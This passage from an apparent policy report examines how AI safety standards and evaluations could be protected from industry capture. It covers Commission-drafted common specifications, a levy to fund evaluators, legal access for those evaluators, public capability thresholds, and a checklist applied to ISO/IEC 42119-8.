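Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, want to take some standards away from private bodies. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes their plan for two tracks. CEN and CENELEC would keep standards that make products work together or provide minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would preside over the drafting of standards that affect people whose interests conflict with the provider's, or that are politically contentious. These would become "common specifications", which the AI Act already allows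 and which give companies the same presumption of compliance as harmonised standards.

The case for this is that some of the decisions are political. An engineer can measure how often a hiring tool wrongly rejects qualified women, but what rate is acceptable is a political question. In *Inclusive AI governance*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) makes the related point that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to settle questions about fundamental rights.

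The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to write common specifications. It values the industry knowledge and consensus behind private standards, and would reconsider only if the finished standards proved inadequate. Yeung and Shaw saw JTC 21's missed deadline as a chance for the Commission to step in, but the open, participatory process they want could easily take as long as the one it would replace.

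Moving the drafting to the Commission would also move the lobbying there. Model developers obtained several changes to the Code of Practice even though independent experts wrote it. In the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), four civil society organisations also allege a conflict of interest in the Commission's appointment of a special envoy for industrial AI. This is so far only an allegation, but a similar complaint about whoever led the drafting of a common specification could damage trust in the result.

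A common specification would probably be easier to scrutinise. Drafters of the Code published each version, so outsiders could see what developers gained from the Code, whereas JTC 21's rules prevent it from publishing its drafts. Under the two-track plan, someone would still have to decide which track each standard belongs on, and a company that preferred the private route would describe its standard as purely technical. Yeung and Shaw acknowledge that the criteria for this decision need more work.

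### Paying evaluators and giving them access

Independent assessors who rely on donations can run out of money. Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025) reports that JECFA depends mainly on extra contributions from government agencies, and that a drop in these contributions forced it to limit its October 2025 meeting to arsenic. JECFA also postponed its evaluation of dioxins and a whole meeting on veterinary drug residues. Delay helps companies whose existing products are under suspicion, although it hurts those that need approval for new ones.

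A compulsory levy on labs would give AI evaluators a steadier income without letting any lab choose or dismiss its own evaluator. Suppose five labs have annual revenues of $40 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion, $10 billion and $5 billion. A levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year, about ten times the reported budget of CAISI, the US government's testing centre. The largest lab would pay $40 million of that, so evaluators would need a reserve or a government guarantee in case that lab moved abroad or had a bad year.

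Drug regulation shows how the design of a levy can give the companies that pay it influence over their regulator. American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's drug reviews. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals, including review times, with the industry. A levy to fund AI evaluators would be safer if the law fixed the rate permanently and gave the labs no say over timetables or methods. Even so, it would not weaken the social ties between evaluators and lab staff, and careful labs would have to pay it as well as careless ones.

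Funding does little to help evaluators who cannot examine the model. A law could give private evaluators a right of access like the Commission's, but this right would be useful only if it covered unreleased models and versions without the usual safeguards.

The law would also have to cover publication, to avoid a repeat of Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's report. It could let labs request redactions but have an official with security clearance decide on each one and record whether the reason was public danger or commercial harm. Readers would then at least know how much was redacted for each reason.

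Compulsory access has drawbacks. Every additional person with access to a model is another target for thieves, and companies may become less forthcoming. Under a voluntary arrangement, METR's staff worked in Anthropic's offices and interviewed its employees, whereas a lab that receives a legal demand may hand over only what the demand lists. It makes sense to keep voluntary arrangements where they work and hold the legal right in reserve, since a lab is more likely to give broad access if refusing would bring an order.

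### Public thresholds and a public record of changes

If a public body sets the threshold for dangerous capabilities, a lab cannot reword the threshold after its model crosses it. Legislators have so far let developers set this threshold, which is somewhat reasonable because government bodies have fewer people who understand the models and can take years to change a rule.

A public body short of experts could start with the strictest wording that any lab has already adopted. For automated AI research, this might be Anthropic's "observe or expect" rule. Labs might stop making cautious promises if each one could become law, although a careful lab might be glad to see its rivals bound by the same rules.

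Public bodies are also open to pressure, especially if they have a second duty to defend American technology abroad, as CAISI does. A separate agency without such a duty would be better suited to set the threshold. Labs would supply evidence and could adopt a stricter threshold for themselves.

The easiest safeguard to adopt is to publish every change to a draft with the name of the organisation that proposed it. This makes several channels of capture visible, though it doesn't block any of them. The notes to the second draft of the Code of Practice did something similar for a few changes, and readers can reconstruct part of such a record from the comments that NIST publishes.

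Participants may respond to a public record of proposed changes by making their requests in private. Drafters can discourage this by considering only changes submitted in writing. They can also protect frank discussion by naming organisations instead of individuals and publishing the record when each round of comments closes. The record should include requests that failed. For a body that sells its standards, publishing proposed changes is also less of a threat to revenue than giving away the full text.

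### A checklist for a draft standard

The table applies ten questions to ISO/IEC 42119-8, the international standard for testing generative AI that SC 42 is drafting. The last column gives the answers available to someone outside the committee.

| Question | Warning sign | ISO/IEC 42119-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part, and who pays them? | No public list, or consultants with undisclosed clients | No full list; 250 experts attended SC 42's meeting in April 2026 |
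| Who edits the text? | Staff of a company that it covers | An employee of the non-profit SaferAI; MLCommons, a benchmark consortium, contributes to one part |
| Who assessed the risks, and with whose data? | Only the companies | SC 42 has no separate body of risk assessors |
| Can outsiders see each change and who proposed it? | They see only the finished text | No, working drafts are confidential |
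| Which industry requests failed? | Nobody keeps a record | Unknown |
| Is it looser than an independent baseline in scope, limit, evidence, checking or consequences? | Looser on any of the five without a stated reason | Unknown |
| Who sets the limit and decides whether a model has crossed it? | The developer does both | Unknown |
| Which companies already met each requirement? | Only the leading labs, with no clear gain in safety | Unknown |
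| Who can revise it, and how quickly? | The developer alone, or nobody for years | National bodies, typically every five years |
| What legal force could it gain, and may governments be stricter? | Full protection from liability, or a ban on stricter rules | Voluntary; possible weight in WTO disputes, where stricter rules remain lawful if a government can justify them |

An outsider can answer six of the ten questions. The editor's independence from the labs is a good sign, while the missing list of participants and the confidential drafts are bad ones. The four unanswered questions are a bigger problem because they bear most directly on how strict the standard is. Without those answers, someone outside the committee cannot yet tell whether anyone has captured the standard, though the gaps do not suggest that anyone has.

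To learn more, an assessor can apply to join a national committee, as the Commission recommends for European standards. Members can see the drafts and comments, but confidentiality rules limit what they can publish. Alternatively, the assessor can wait until national bodies open the draft to public comment, save a copy, and score it on the five parts of strictness before the final vote. The assessor should also ask the national body at that stage for the comments it received, the name of the organisation behind each one, and the committee's responses. A legislator considering whether to give the standard legal force has more leverage and can make publication of these comments, names and responses a condition.
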